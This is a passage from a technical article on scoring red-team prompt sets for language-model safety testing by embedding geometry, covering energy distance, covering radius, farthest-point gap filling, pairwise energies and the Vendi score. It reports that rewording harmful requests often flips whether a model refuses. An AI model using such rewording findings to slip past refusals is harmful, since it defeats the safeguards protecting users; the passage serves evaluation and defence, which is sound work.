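Suppose three prompts are 0.4 apart from one another, three reference texts are also 0.4 apart, and every prompt is 1.2 from every reference text. Then E = 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 = 1.6. There are 20 ways to label three of the six texts as prompts. Two of them keep the original groups together and give 1.6. The other 18 mix the groups and give −0.18, since E can be negative when self-pairs are left out. The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.1, even though the groups are completely separate, because very small sets can't produce strong evidence of a mismatch.

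Large samples require a lot of computation. With 10,000 prompts and 100,000 reference texts, the full table of distances has about 12 billion entries. Stone's software can measure distances only to a chosen set of landmark texts, and using 1,000 landmarks would make the table 110 times smaller. The p-value stays valid if the program shuffles labels separately among the landmarks and among the remaining texts, but the test becomes less sensitive.

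The test assumes the texts are independent draws, but red-team prompts often come in families of rewordings. Shuffling breaks up the families, which makes the null range too narrow and the p-value too small. Keeping only one prompt from each family avoids most of this error.

A low p-value also doesn't mean that the red team did badly. Few teams want their prompts to be indistinguishable from a reference sample, and with enough prompts the test will detect even a trivial difference. The null range is more useful for judging how large a difference is. If two prompt sets of the same size have energy distances of 0.03 and 0.08 from the same reference sample, and shuffling the labels rarely gives a distance above 0.004, both sets differ from the target and the second differs much more.

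### Rare regions and other blind spots

Cap discrepancy weights every region by its share of the target, so it barely registers the loss of a small one. Suppose that a region holds a share ε of the target, and that a prompt set matches the rest perfectly but has nothing in that region. The difference between the two distributions is then proportional to ε, and squaring it gives

E = ε² × (energy distance between the region and the rest).

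For comparison, Gerber and colleagues calculated that n random draws from the target itself have an average energy distance from it of (mean distance)/n, with self-pairs included. In the next table, the mean distance within the target is about 1 and n is 1,000, so the average sampling noise is about 0.001. The energy distance between the region and the rest is 0.5.

| Region's share of the target | Energy distance from omitting it | Relative to sampling noise |
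|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.031 | 31 |
| 5% | 0.00125 | 1.25 |
| 1% | 0.00005 | 0.05 |
| 0.05% | 0.000000125 | 0.000125 |

The last row has the share of self-harm queries that Yu and colleagues report for WildChat. A red team that measured itself against ordinary chatbot traffic could skip self-harm without visibly affecting its score. The team would need about 8 million prompts to bring the average noise down to the size of the omission's effect. If the target weights four harms equally, as in the first row, the same omission stands out. A team that cares about rare harms should therefore raise their weight in the target, or compute a separate energy distance within each category.

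Matching real traffic perfectly wouldn't solve the problem either. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers 520 independent prompts that produce no harmful output. This result multiplies the odds that the harm rate is 0.1% rather than 0.05% by 0.77, which is hardly any evidence, however diverse the prompts are. Kaur proposes using attacks that would succeed often against an unsafe model and rarely against a safe one.

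The energy distance can also be small when prompts with different meanings are embedded close together. Frias's instructions to withhold and to administer a study drug are only 0.28 apart. If 5% of the target consisted of requests to administer the drug and the prompt set had requests to withhold it instead, the energy distance would be at most 0.05² × 2 × 0.28, or 0.0014, which is about the size of the noise for 1,000 prompts.

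High dimensions may hide larger differences too. *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions* (2019) shows that, as the number of dimensions grows, the energy distance detects only differences in the mean and in the total variance. For unit vectors with mean μ, the total variance is 1 − ‖μ‖², so two sets with the same mean also have the same total variance. In that limit, the test would compare only the two means. *Interpoint Distance Based Two Sample Tests in High Dimension* (2019) reaches a similar conclusion and recommends replacing straight-line distance with the sum of absolute coordinate differences, though this would break the connection with caps.

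Text embeddings vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates, so the problem may be milder for them. A team can check by computing the first term of the series for E, which is ‖μ_X − μ_Y‖²/√2, where μ_X and μ_Y are the mean embeddings of the prompts and the reference texts. If this term accounts for nearly all of E, the score mostly measures how far the average prompt is from the average reference text, and two prompt sets with quite different clusters could score almost the same.

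## Finding the largest untested gap: the covering radius

The covering radius is the distance from a prompt set to the point in the input space farthest from it. A single gap determines its value, even if that gap takes up a small share of the space and the prompts cover everything else well. Cap discrepancy, by contrast, barely changes when a prompt set misses a small region.

### The largest empty cap

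For prompts with unit embeddings x₁, …, x_N, the covering radius is

ρ = max_y min_j ‖y − x_j‖,

where y ranges over the whole sphere. The minimum is the distance from y to its nearest prompt, and the maximum picks the y for which that distance is largest. Brauchart and Grabner explain that the measure comes from facility location, the problem of placing facilities so that nobody is too far from the nearest one. It also goes by the names mesh norm and fill radius.

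An and Zhuang (2026), in *A Survey on Spherical Designs*, describe the covering radius both as the radius of the largest hole between the points and as the smallest radius at which equal caps centred on the points cover the sphere. The two are equal because, as the caps grow, the last point they cover is the one farthest from its nearest centre. Many papers give the radius as an angle α, which corresponds to a straight-line distance of 2 sin(α/2) on the unit sphere.

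The six corners of an octahedron leave their largest holes at the centres of its eight faces. Each centre is 54.7° from the nearest corner, a distance of 0.92. Adding six copies of one corner made the discrepancy worse than that of two opposite points, but left the covering radius at 0.92. Adding prompts can never increase the covering radius, so including reworded versions of an attack can't worsen a team's score. But larger sets tend to score better just because they are larger, so comparisons should use sets of equal size.

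### Why no prompt set covers the whole sphere

Let σ(θ) be the share of the sphere's area inside a cap of angle θ. N such caps have a total area of N × σ(θ), counting overlaps more than once, so they can cover the sphere only if

N × σ(θ) ≥ 1.

In n dimensions, a cap of angular radius θ covers a fraction σ(θ) of the sphere, equal to the integral of (sin s)^(n−2) from 0 to θ divided by the same integral from 0 to π. *CapCover Filter* (Biton, Hahiashvili et al., 2026) proves a simpler upper limit, σ(θ) ≤ ½ (sin θ)^(n−1) for angles up to 90°. Covering the sphere therefore takes at least 2/(sin θ)^(n−1) caps of that radius.

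A 60° cap is a generous neighbourhood, since it includes every text with a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the prompt at its centre. In 10 dimensions it contains 5.9% of the sphere, so covering the sphere takes at least 18 caps. In 768 dimensions, covering the sphere takes more than 10^48 caps by the simpler limit and more than 10^49 by the exact cap area.

The actual number is even higher, because caps that cover a sphere have to overlap. For six caps on the ordinary sphere, the area bound gives an angular radius of 48.2°, but caps centred on the vertices of an octahedron need 54.7° to cover the sphere.

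The next table also gives the median distance from a location on the sphere to the nearest of N random prompts. This distance is the angle θ that solves (1 − σ(θ))^N = ½, because the left side is the probability that all N prompts fall outside the cap of angular radius θ around a given location.

| Dimensions | 60° caps needed, at least | Nearest of 1,000 | Nearest of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
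| 3 | 4 | 3.0° | 0.1° |
| 10 | 18 | 33° | 15° |
| 20 | 96 | 49° | 32° |
| 768 | 10^49 | 83.4° | 80.0° |

In 768 dimensions, increasing the number of prompts from 1,000 to 1,000,000 brings the nearest one only 3.4° closer. The angle to the nearest prompt goes from about 3.2 to about 4.8 standard deviations below 90°, where the standard deviation is that of the angle between random directions.

The worst-covered location is farther from its nearest prompt than a typical location is. The chance that N random points in n dimensions all lie in one hemisphere equals the chance of getting fewer than n heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. For 1,000 prompts in 768 dimensions, that means fewer than 768 heads in 999 tosses, which is practically certain. The opposite hemisphere is then empty, so the covering radius is above 90°. With many embedding models, real prompts leave a hemisphere empty no matter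 how many there are.

Arranging the points more cleverly than at random would help little in high dimensions. Reznikov and Saff (2015), in *The covering radius of randomly distributed points on a manifold*, proved that the expected covering radius of N random points on S^d shrinks like (ln N / N)^(1/d), times a constant that depends only on d. On the ordinary sphere the constant is 2, so 10,000 random points leave a largest hole of about 0.06, three times the minimum that the area bound allows. The best possible rate is N^(−1/d), and Womersley (2017), in *Efficient Spherical Designs with Good Geometric Properties*, notes that suitable spherical designs achieve it. Random points fall short of this rate by a factor of (ln N)^(1/d), which for a million points is 3.7 on the ordinary sphere but only 1.15 when d = 19. Brauchart, Reznikov and colleagues (2015), in *Random Point Sets on the Sphere*,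 found that the average hole size for random points already shrinks at the best possible rate.

### Gaps at the reference texts

The usable version of the measure looks for gaps only where the target has texts. For a reference sample y₁, …, y_M, a program computes the distance from each text to its nearest prompt:

r_i = min_j ‖y_i − x_j‖.

The relative covering radius is the largest r_i. With 10,000 prompts and 100,000 reference texts, the program computes a billion distances but needs to keep only the smallest for each text. *Whispering Wisely* (2026) uses the same quantity to choose training data for speech recognition. It looks for the k samples that minimize the largest distance from any sample to its nearest chosen one, which is known as the k-centre problem.

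The covering radius is the largest r_i, so it depends on a single text, and a team should also report quantiles of the r_i. The figures for these two prompt sets are invented.

| Distance to nearest prompt | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 1.30 |
| Set B | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.06 | 1.12 |

Set B has the smaller relative covering radius, but set A is closer to the reference sample at every other quantile. Someone has to read the text at 1.30 to decide which result matters more. If it is a page of pasted error messages, the team can remove it from the reference sample and recompute both rows. If it is the only request in the sample that uses a cipher, set A does not cover that type of attack.

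Quantiles have the opposite weakness. If a harm is rare enough, every text about it could lie beyond the 99th percentile, and how far beyond would not change the percentile. Computing the quantiles separately for each category of harm avoids this.

The distances also need a baseline, because a nearest distance of 0.74 may be small for one embedding model and large for another. One option is to draw N more texts at random from the target, treat them as the prompts, and compute the same quantiles. If the red team's median distance is well above this baseline, its prompts cover the target less closely than random draws would.

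Real texts can be far from everything in even a large collection. Biton and colleagues stored 80,000 texts from each of five sources, including the chatbot conversations in WildChat, and used MiniLM embeddings to compare them with 20,000 other texts from the same source. Their filter rejects a new text only if its cosine similarity to every stored text is below 0.95, which means they are all more than 18° away. It rejected between about 20% and nearly 100% of the new texts, depending on the source, so at least that many were this far from everything stored. The stored and new texts came from different parts of each collection, which may have made the gaps larger than random draws would.

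### Writing prompts where the gaps are

A list of reference texts sorted by r_i tells a red team which kinds of text its prompts have come least close to. The standard way to work through such a list is farthest-point selection, which Teofilo Gonzalez introduced in 1985. *Approximating k-Center via Farthest-First on $\delta$-Covers* (2026) states it for choosing points from a fixed collection, starting with an arbitrary one. A red team can start from its existing prompts instead:

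1. Compute r_i for every reference text.
2. Read the text with the largest r_i, and discard it if it is junk.
3. Write a prompt that tests what the text represents, embed it, and check that it lands close to the text.
4. Replace each r_i with the distance from y_i to the new prompt, if that is smaller.
5. Repeat until the budget runs out or the largest r_i is small enough.

Suppose six reference texts lie on a circle at 0°, 10°, 20°, 60°, 100° and 170°, and the only prompt is at 0°. The text at 170° is farthest away, so the team puts a prompt there. The text at 100° is now farthest, at 70° from its nearest prompt, so the team puts another prompt there. The largest remaining gap is the 40° between the text at 60° and the prompt at 100°. The two new prompts have reduced the largest gap from 170° to 40°, but prompts at 80° and 170° would have reduced it to 20°.

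The method's largest gap is never more than twice the smallest possible, the ratio reached in this example. Biton and colleagues' proof also works when the team keeps its existing prompts. Let R be the largest gap after the method adds k prompts at reference texts, and let R* be the smallest that any k additions could achieve. The k chosen texts and the text still farthest from any prompt are all at least R from one another and from the original prompts. If R is larger than R*, none of these k + 1 texts is within R* of an original prompt, so in the best solution each must be within R* of one of the k new prompts. Two of the texts must therefore share a new prompt, which puts them at most 2R* apart. Since they are also at least R apart, R is at most 2R*.

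This guarantee concerns only the largest gap. Biton and colleagues point out that the method selects by distance alone, so it can pick isolated points while dense clusters remain inside wide caps. In a reference sample, the isolated points may be garbled text or rare languages. A team with a small budget could instead choose, at each step, the text with the most uncovered texts within a fixed distance. That would leave some isolated texts uncovered but cover more of the target per prompt.

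### How much of the target lies farther away

Farthest-point selection puts prompts next to the texts in the reference sample, so the r_i soon understate the gaps in the rest of the target. For example, a team that copied its whole reference sample into its prompt set would have a relative covering radius of zero. The team has to measure the finished set's coverage on fresh texts drawn from the target.

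Suppose a share p of the target lies farther than r from every red-team prompt. The chance that m fresh reference prompts, drawn independently from the target, all lie within r of a red-team prompt is (1 − p)^m. For m = 3,000, this chance is 5% when p is 0.0998% and lower when p is larger. So if 3,000 fresh reference prompts all lie within r, the team can state with 95% confidence that at most about 0.1% of the target lies farther away.

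Doctors use the same rule for complications they have not yet seen. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons an upper limit of 3/n on the risk of a complication after n patients without it, for n above 30. The team doesn't have to choose r in advance, because the statement also holds if r is the largest of the 3,000 distances. If r is fixed in advance and five of the 3,000 texts lie beyond it, the upper limit rises to about 0.35%.

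The fresh texts must be independent draws from the target. If they come from 300 users who each sent ten similar messages, they contain much less information than 3,000 independent messages would. The result also doesn't show what is in the remaining 0.1%, which in ordinary chatbot traffic could include every request about self-harm. A team that cares about a rare category should draw fresh texts from within it, and 300 are enough to bound the uncovered share of that category at about 1%.

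Distances don't measure how the model responds. If the team also runs the 3,000 fresh prompts and none draws an unsafe response, the same calculation gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the rate of unsafe responses on the target, without an embedding. Kaur calculates that 299 independent prompts without a failure rule out a harm rate of 1% at the same level of confidence. Running the prompts costs more because the team has to generate and judge every response, but it measures harm directly, so it is the better use of a fresh sample where the budget allows.

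### When a small gap would show that untested prompts are safe

It is tempting to reason that if every untested prompt is close to a tested one, and the model handled all the tested ones safely, the untested ones must be safe too. This follows only if harm can't change quickly as the embedding changes. Let h(x) be a harm score between 0 and 1 for the model's response to prompt x, averaged over many responses because they vary. The condition is that for some number L, every two prompts satisfy

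|h(x) − h(y)| ≤ L × ‖x − y‖.

A scoring function is L-Lipschitz if the scores of any two attacks differ by at most L times the distance between them. For such functions, Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, prove a bound for attacks on models that grade the steps of another model's reasoning. If every tested attack scores at most ε and every possible attack is within distance r of a tested one, then no attack scores above ε + L × r. This follows because an untested attack's score differs from that of its nearest tested neighbour by at most L × r.

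Suppose that two prompts have a cosine similarity of 0.95 and the model's harm score is 0 on one and 1 on the other. The distance between them is √(2 − 1.9), or 0.316, so L is at least 1/0.316 = 3.16. Now assume that L is also 3.16 in a part of the space where every tested prompt scores 0. To guarantee that every untested prompt there scores below 0.5, each must be less than 0.5/3.16 = 0.158 from a tested prompt, which means a cosine similarity above 0.9875.

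More generally, if δ is the distance between the closest two prompts with scores of 0 and 1, gaps must be smaller than δ/2 to guarantee that untested prompts score below 0.5. With gaps of δ or more, there is no guarantee, because an untested prompt could score 1.

No red team can run enough prompts to shrink the largest gap to 0.158. Text embeddings have a low effective dimension, so suppose they fill a sphere in only 20 dimensions. By the limit that Biton and colleagues proved, covering that sphere takes at least 3.5 × 10^15 prompts. At a million prompts per second, this would take about 110 years. Even if text occupied only a millionth of the sphere, by the same area argument, covering it would take at least 3.5 billion prompts.

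The true value of L is probably higher than 3.16. A team can estimate L by dividing the difference in harm scores by the distance for every pair of tested prompts and taking the largest result. This gives only a lower limit, since the score could change more steeply between an untested pair. Adeola tested near-copies that each had one wrong fact, and their average cosine similarity to the originals was 0.99. If a pair that close had scores of 0 and 1, L would be at least 7.1, and covering the 20-dimensional sphere finely enough would take about four million times as many prompts as with L = 3.16. If two prompts had identical embeddings and different scores, no finite L would work.

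Rewording a request often changes whether a model refuses it. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) tested harmful requests in five forms with the same meaning. For roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the requests, the model refused some forms and complied with others. Testing one randomly chosen form revealed on average 53% of the unsafe behaviour found by testing all five, and testing three revealed 85%. These figures don't give L, because two forms with the same meaning can have distant embeddings, but they make it unlikely that harm changes smoothly. The weak predictions that Bhuiya and colleagues obtained from neighbouring prompts also suggest this, although they measured response quality instead of harm.

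A model may also switch abruptly from refusing to complying. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) gives an example from programs that predict how a physical system behaves. If the outputs of the program and the system each change by at most L per unit of distance, and differ from each other by at most ε at tested points, they differ by at most 2L × r + ε anywhere within r of a tested point. The factor of 2 is there because both outputs can change over that distance. But a wall in the system causes a sudden jump, which no finite L allows, so this bound doesn't apply to a program that omits the wall.

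Teams sometimes report the share of the space they have covered instead of the largest gap, but this share doesn't bound the worst harm either. Shihab and Afrin prove this and illustrate it with a simulated grid of 576 cells with known severities, scaled so that the worst was 1. As their search filled cells, they reduced the severity of each filled cell to nearly zero. The worst remaining severity was 0.95 with 55% of the cells filled, still 0.95 at 82%, and 0.62 at 96%. The covered share does bound how many cells can be severe, since at 96% coverage at most 4% of the cells can be worse than the filled ones. Similarly, knowing that at most 0.1% of the target lies beyond r doesn't bound the worst harm in that 0.1%.

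Gaps help a red team decide what to try next, even when they can't be used to certify anything. The team has no results for inputs similar to those in a large gap, and testing there is worthwhile if failures tend to cluster. This assumption is much weaker than a limit on L that holds everywhere. Software testers have relied on it for years in adaptive random testing, which draws several candidate inputs at random and runs the one farthest from those already run.

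In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) tried a version of this method on 46 prompt templates for tasks such as logic and arithmetic, where a failure is a wrong answer. They also proposed measuring distance only from inputs the model had handled correctly, so the search can return to areas where it has already found failures. A red team could do the same when it wants more examples of a weakness.

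Each method received a score from 0 to 100 for how early it found the failures, with a random order scoring about 50. The best distance tested uses no embedding. It measures how much better two texts compress together than separately, and it raised the score by 7 points on average and by 34 on one task. Sentence embeddings scored 62 on arithmetic, where random order scored 51, but only 37 on a task about word order, where random order scored 49. A red team can check its own embedding the same way, by replaying an earlier campaign in farthest-first order and in random order and counting how many prompts each takes to reach the known failures.

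## Scoring spread by energy and pairwise distance

An energy score adds up a penalty for every pair of prompts, with larger penalties for closer pairs. It uses only the distances between prompts and needs no target distribution, so it measures how varied the prompts are, not how much of the target they cover. The covering radius, by contrast, depends on the largest gap between the prompt set and its target.

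### Riesz, logarithmic and Gaussian energy

For prompts with unit embeddings x₁, …, x_N and a power s above 0, the Riesz energy is

E_s = Σ_{i≠j} 1/‖x_i − x_j‖^s.

With s = 1, E_s is the Coulomb energy, which N equal electric charges on a sphere minimise by moving as far apart as they can. The logarithmic energy uses log(1/‖x_i − x_j‖) as the penalty instead, so minimising it maximises the product of all the distances. Brauchart and Grabner show that E_s is close to N(N − 1) + s × (logarithmic energy) when s is close to 0, so a very small s ranks prompt sets of equal size in nearly the same order as the logarithmic energy.

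Both penalties grow without limit as two prompts approach each other, and one exact duplicate makes either energy infinite. Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, use a penalty that never exceeds 1. Their "uniformity" score is

log of the average of exp(−t‖x_i − x_j‖²) over all pairs,

where t is usually 2. The score is 0 when all the points coincide and about −4 for random points in high dimensions. Wang and Isola designed it to judge how evenly an embedding model spreads its data, and they proved that only the uniform distribution minimises the average penalty. A red team can apply the formula to its prompts, but the result then reflects both the embedding model and the prompts.

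Riesz and logarithmic energies grow with the number of pairs, so comparisons should use the mean over pairs. Even with the mean, it is safer to compare sets of equal size.

### What the power s controls

When s is small, the penalty changes slowly with distance and the energy reflects the overall arrangement. As s grows, the closest pairs contribute more of the total. In the limit, only the closest pair matters, and the best arrangement maximizes the smallest distance. The botanist P. M. L. Tammes studied this problem to explain the surface structure of pollen grains.

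Suppose that a set of 10,000 prompts has one pair of near-duplicates 0.01 apart, and every other pair is perpendicular and so √2 apart. With s = 1, the close pair has a penalty of 100 instead of 0.707, which raises the mean over all 49,995,000 pairs by 99.3/49,995,000, or about 0.000002. The increase is much greater for larger s.

| s | Penalty for the close pair | Total for all other pairs | Close pair's share of the energy |
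|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 35 million | 0.0003% |
| 2 | 10,000 | 25 million | 0.04% |
| 3 | 1 million | 18 million | 5% |
| 4 | 100 million | 12 million | 89% |
| 10 | 10^20 | 1.6 million | almost 100% |

Brauchart and Grabner place the change from long-range to short-range behaviour at s = d, the dimension of the sphere, which is 767 for embeddings with 768 numbers. But that threshold describes points arranged to minimise the energy, which have no near-duplicates. In this example, a single pair starts to dominate the energy between s = 3 and s = 4, so s = 1 or 2 is better for measuring overall balance. At s = 10 the energy measures little more than the smallest distance, which is easier to report directly.

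### What minimising the energy achieves

For every s above 0, sets that minimise the Riesz energy approach the uniform distribution as N grows. *On Separation of Minimal Riesz Energy Points on Spheres in Euclidean Spaces* (Kuijlaars, Saff and Sun, 2007) proves that, on a d-dimensional sphere, no two points of such a set are closer than a constant times N^(−1/d) when s is at least d − 1 and below d. An earlier result covers s above d. For s = 1 on the ordinary sphere, the paper gives a lower bound of 0.87/√N on the smallest distance, while the best possible arrangement achieves about 3.81/√N. With 10,000 points, the bound is 0.009 and the best possible distance is about 0.038. In 768-dimensional space, d is 767 and the theorem applies only when s is at least 766, so it gives no guarantee for the small values of s that suit prompt sets.

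The lowest-energy arrangement can change with s. For five points on the ordinary sphere, Brauchart and Grabner cite numerical results in which two opposite poles with a triangle around the equator have the lowest energy for s from 2 to about 15.05. Above that, a pyramid with a square base has lower energy.

Minimising energy doesn't necessarily give a low cap discrepancy. On the ordinary sphere, the worst-case discrepancy of N points that minimise Coulomb energy shrinks no faster than N^(−1/2), the same rate as for random points. The best arrangements achieve N^(−3/4), apart from a possible logarithmic factor. Mean-square discrepancy is more closely linked to pairwise distances, because by Stolarsky's principle a set of N points minimises it exactly when it maximises the sum of those distances.

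### Why average cosine is a weak score

The average cosine similarity between prompts is easy to compute and seems a natural measure of variety. Its weakness becomes clear when we add up the squared distances over all ordered pairs, including each prompt with itself:

Σᵢ Σⱼ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = Σᵢ Σⱼ (2 − 2xᵢ·xⱼ) = 2N² − 2‖x₁ + … + x_N‖² = 2N²(1 − ‖μ‖²),

where μ is the mean embedding. The total depends only on the length of μ, and so does the average cosine, which equals ‖μ‖². Any set whose mean is zero therefore gets a perfect score, even if half the prompts are at one point and half at the opposite point.

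*Generalizing and Decoupling Neural Collapse via Hyperspherical Uniformity Gap* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example for classifiers. If a network puts five classes at the north pole and five at the south pole, a criterion based on squared distances reaches its best value, even though the network can't tell apart the five classes at either pole.

Text embeddings rarely point in opposite directions, but the same weakness appears in more realistic sets. Suppose set A contains 50 copies each of two prompts with perpendicular embeddings, and set B contains 100 different prompts, with a cosine of 0.5 between every pair. Over distinct pairs, the average cosine is 0.495 for set A and 0.5 for set B, so this score ranks set A as slightly more varied. The mean distance is 0.71 for set A and 1 for set B, so it sensibly ranks set B as more varied.

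The difference is in how much the cosines vary, since those in set A are all 0 or 1. *On the Similarities of Embeddings in Contrastive Learning* (2025) also found that the arrangement of embeddings depends on the variance of their similarities.

Taking the square root of each squared distance before averaging is enough to fix the problem with opposite points. In 1956 Göran Björck determined which distributions maximise the mean of ‖x − y‖^p, and Tan (2016), in *Energy optimization for distributions on the sphere*, gives a more elementary proof:

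- For p between 0 and 2, only the uniform distribution does.
- For p = 2, every distribution with mean zero does.
- For p above 2, only an equal split between two opposite points does.

The mean squared distance can't exceed 2, by the formula above. Two equal clumps at opposite points reach 2 because half of the ordered pairs have a squared distance of 0 and half have 4. For a given mean squared distance, the mean distance is largest when all the distances are equal. It would be √2, or about 1.41, if every squared distance were 2, but for the two clumps it is the average of √0 and √4, which is 1. The uniform distribution has a mean distance of 4/3 on the ordinary sphere and 1.41 in 768 dimensions.

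Averaging angles instead of cosines doesn't help, because Tan also proves that every distribution symmetric about the centre, including two opposite clumps, maximises the average angle.

Wang and Isola are partly wrong to state that any distribution with zero mean optimises the average dot product "or Euclidean distances". This is true of squared distances but not of ordinary ones, as the two clumps show. The error doesn't affect their Gaussian score, but a reader who relied on it might reject mean distance for a fault that only average cosine has.

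The same distinction holds for small sets. Liu and colleagues consider penalties that are decreasing, convex functions of squared distance, meaning that the decrease never speeds up as squared distance grows. For up to n + 1 points in n dimensions, the regular simplex, in which all points are equally far apart, minimises the total of every such penalty. It is the only minimiser if the penalty is strictly convex, as the Riesz, logarithmic and Gaussian penalties and the negative of distance are. The negative of squared distance is only linear in squared distance, so very uneven sets can tie with the simplex.

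### When prompts vary in only a few directions

Filling a few slots in one template can produce thousands of distinct prompts whose embeddings vary in only a few directions. Researchers who train embedding models call the equivalent problem dimensional collapse. Fang, Li and colleagues simulated it in *Rethinking the Uniformity Metric in Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) by drawing random vectors and setting a share of their coordinates to zero. The Gaussian score hardly changed even when 80% of the coordinates were zero.

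This happens because random directions are nearly perpendicular in both 154 and 768 dimensions. With t = 2, random points in k dimensions score about −4 + 8/k, which is −3.99 for 768 dimensions, −3.95 for 154 and −3.5 for 16. Identical points score 0. The mean distance changes even less, from 1.4140 in 768 dimensions to 1.4131 in 154.

Fang and colleagues propose four requirements for a uniformity score. Reordering the points or copying the whole set should not change the score, while repeating every coordinate or appending zeros to every vector should make it worse. The Gaussian score meets only the reordering requirement. Copying the set changes it because the average leaves out self-pairs but includes each point paired with its copy.

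They suggest replacing it with an approximate Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution must move to become another. Treating both the embeddings and the uniform target as normal distributions gives

W₂ = √(‖μ‖² + 1 + tr Σ − (2/√n) × tr Σ^(1/2)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the embeddings and tr adds up its diagonal entries. Lower values are better. In one test, Fang and colleagues added W₂ to the training of MoCo v2, an image model, on the CIFAR-100 collection. W₂ fell from 1.07 to 0.28 and the collapsed directions disappeared, while the Gaussian score moved only from −3.60 to −3.86. Accuracy at recognising images rose from 60.3% to 63.7%, so the collapse probably did some harm.

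W₂ can miss clustering because it depends only on the mean and covariance. For example, W₂ is exactly 0 when prompts are divided equally among the 1,536 points where the axes of a 768-dimensional space meet the sphere, no matter how many prompts share each point. *T-REGS* (Mordacq, Loiseaux et al., 2025) criticises covariance-based training methods for the same reason, and adds that computing W₂ may be numerically unstable.

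Mordacq and colleagues instead propose the length of the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. The tree contains a link from every point to its nearest neighbour, and nearest-neighbour distances are more sensitive to lost dimensions than average distances are. For 10,000 random points, the median distance to the nearest neighbour is about 1.31 in 768 dimensions and 1.18 in 154. They say their score meets all four of Fang's requirements. But appending zeros to every point leaves all the distances unchanged, and therefore the length of the tree too.

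*PLDiv* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) uses the same tree to measure the diversity of datasets. The main version of its score is a quarter of the sum of the squared link lengths. Exact duplicates add links of length zero, so they don't affect the score, which suits a team that cares only about the distinct prompts it tried. However, adding a new prompt can lower the score. Two perpendicular prompts score 0.5, and adding a third halfway between them lowers the score to 0.29. This makes it a poor measure of coverage, which should never fall when a team adds a prompt.

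### The Vendi score

The Vendi score, which Dan Friedman and Adji Bousso Dieng introduced in 2023, estimates the effective number of different items in a set. Ba and colleagues class it among scores based on spectral entropy, meaning the entropy of a matrix's eigenvalues. Its calculation has three steps:

1. Fill an N × N matrix K with the similarity of every two prompts, giving each prompt a similarity of 1 with itself.
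2. Divide K by N and find its eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_N, which add up to 1.
3. Compute exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), counting any zero eigenvalue as contributing nothing.

The Vendi score is 1 if all the prompts are identical and N if every pair has a similarity of 0. For set A, with its two perpendicular clusters of 50 copies, the matrix K/100 has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and 98 of 0. The score is exp(ln 2) = 2, the number of distinct prompts. If the clusters held 90 and 10 copies, the eigenvalues would be 0.9 and 0.1 and the score would fall to 1.38. Set B scores 19.4, so the Vendi score distinguishes the two sets, which average cosine can't do.

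When the similarity is cosine, the nonzero eigenvalues of K/N are the same as those of the n × n matrix (1/N) Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ. The Vendi score is then the effective rank of the embeddings without subtracting their mean. This has several practical consequences:

- For 10,000 prompts in 768 dimensions, a program can work with a 768 × 768 matrix instead of a 10,000 × 10,000 one.
- The score can't exceed 768, however many different prompts the set contains.
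- An embedding model that gives most texts a high cosine also gives them a low Vendi score, because the largest eigenvalue is at least as large as the average cosine.

Definitions of effective rank differ, so it is worth checking the formula behind a published figure. *IConE* (2026) subtracts the mean and computes the entropy from singular values, which are proportional to the square roots of the covariance eigenvalues. For the earlier example with eigenvalues of 5, 2, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, this gives an effective rank of 5.5 instead of 4.2.

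The Vendi score also depends on the choice of similarity function. With cosine similarity, two equal-sized clusters at opposite points score 1, the same as a single cluster, because the score treats a vector and its negative as one direction. With the Gaussian similarity exp(−2‖x − y‖²), they score 2.

### What each score detects

A missing region affects these scores only through the distances between the remaining prompts. Brauchart and Grabner describe a weighted Riesz energy whose minimisers follow any chosen density, which could in principle be the target's. But using it requires s above d and knowing the target's density at every prompt. In practice, the energy distance and the relative covering radius are better ways to look for missing regions.

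The next table starts with 10,000 random points in 768 dimensions and introduces one defect at a time. The duplicates column moves one pair to a distance of 0.01. The imbalance column replaces a tenth of the points with rewordings of one prompt, all 0.3 apart. In the missing-region column, one half of the sphere is empty, and in the last column the points vary in only 154 dimensions. All values are approximate. Scores that use pairs are averaged over distinct pairs, and the Vendi score uses cosine similarity. Higher values mean more variety for mean distance and the Vendi score, while lower values mean more variety for the other scores.

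Only the energy with s = 10 detects the close pair, and only W₂ and the Vendi score change greatly when dimensions are lost. No score changes much when half of the sphere is empty, although the covering radius would then exceed 90°.

| Score | No defect | Duplicates | Imbalance | Missing region | Lost dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cosine | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.000 |
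| Mean distance | 1.414 | 1.414 | 1.403 | 1.413 | 1.413 |
| Mean Riesz penalty, s = 1 | 0.707 | 0.707 | 0.734 | 0.708 | 0.709 |
| Mean Riesz penalty, s = 10 | 0.032 | 2 × 10^12 | 1,700 | 0.032 | 0.035 |
| Gaussian score, t = 2 | −3.99 | −3.99 | −3.62 | −3.99 | −3.95 |
| W₂ | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.14 | 1.05 |
| Vendi score | 740 | 740 | 530 | 740 | 150 |

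## Testing balance with spherical designs

A spherical t-design is a finite set of points on a sphere over which every polynomial of degree up to t has the same average as over the whole sphere. The degree is the largest number of coordinates multiplied together in any term, so 3x₁x₂ + x₃ has degree 2. Delsarte, Goethals and Seidel introduced the idea in 1977, and mathematicians mainly use designs to compute averages over a sphere from a limited number of points. A red team might hope to do the same by running a balanced set of prompts and taking its failure rate as that of the whole input space.

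### A test that needs only cosines

There are infinitely many polynomials of each degree, but Brauchart and Grabner give an equivalent test that uses only the cosines between pairs of points. For each degree ℓ from 1 to t, compute

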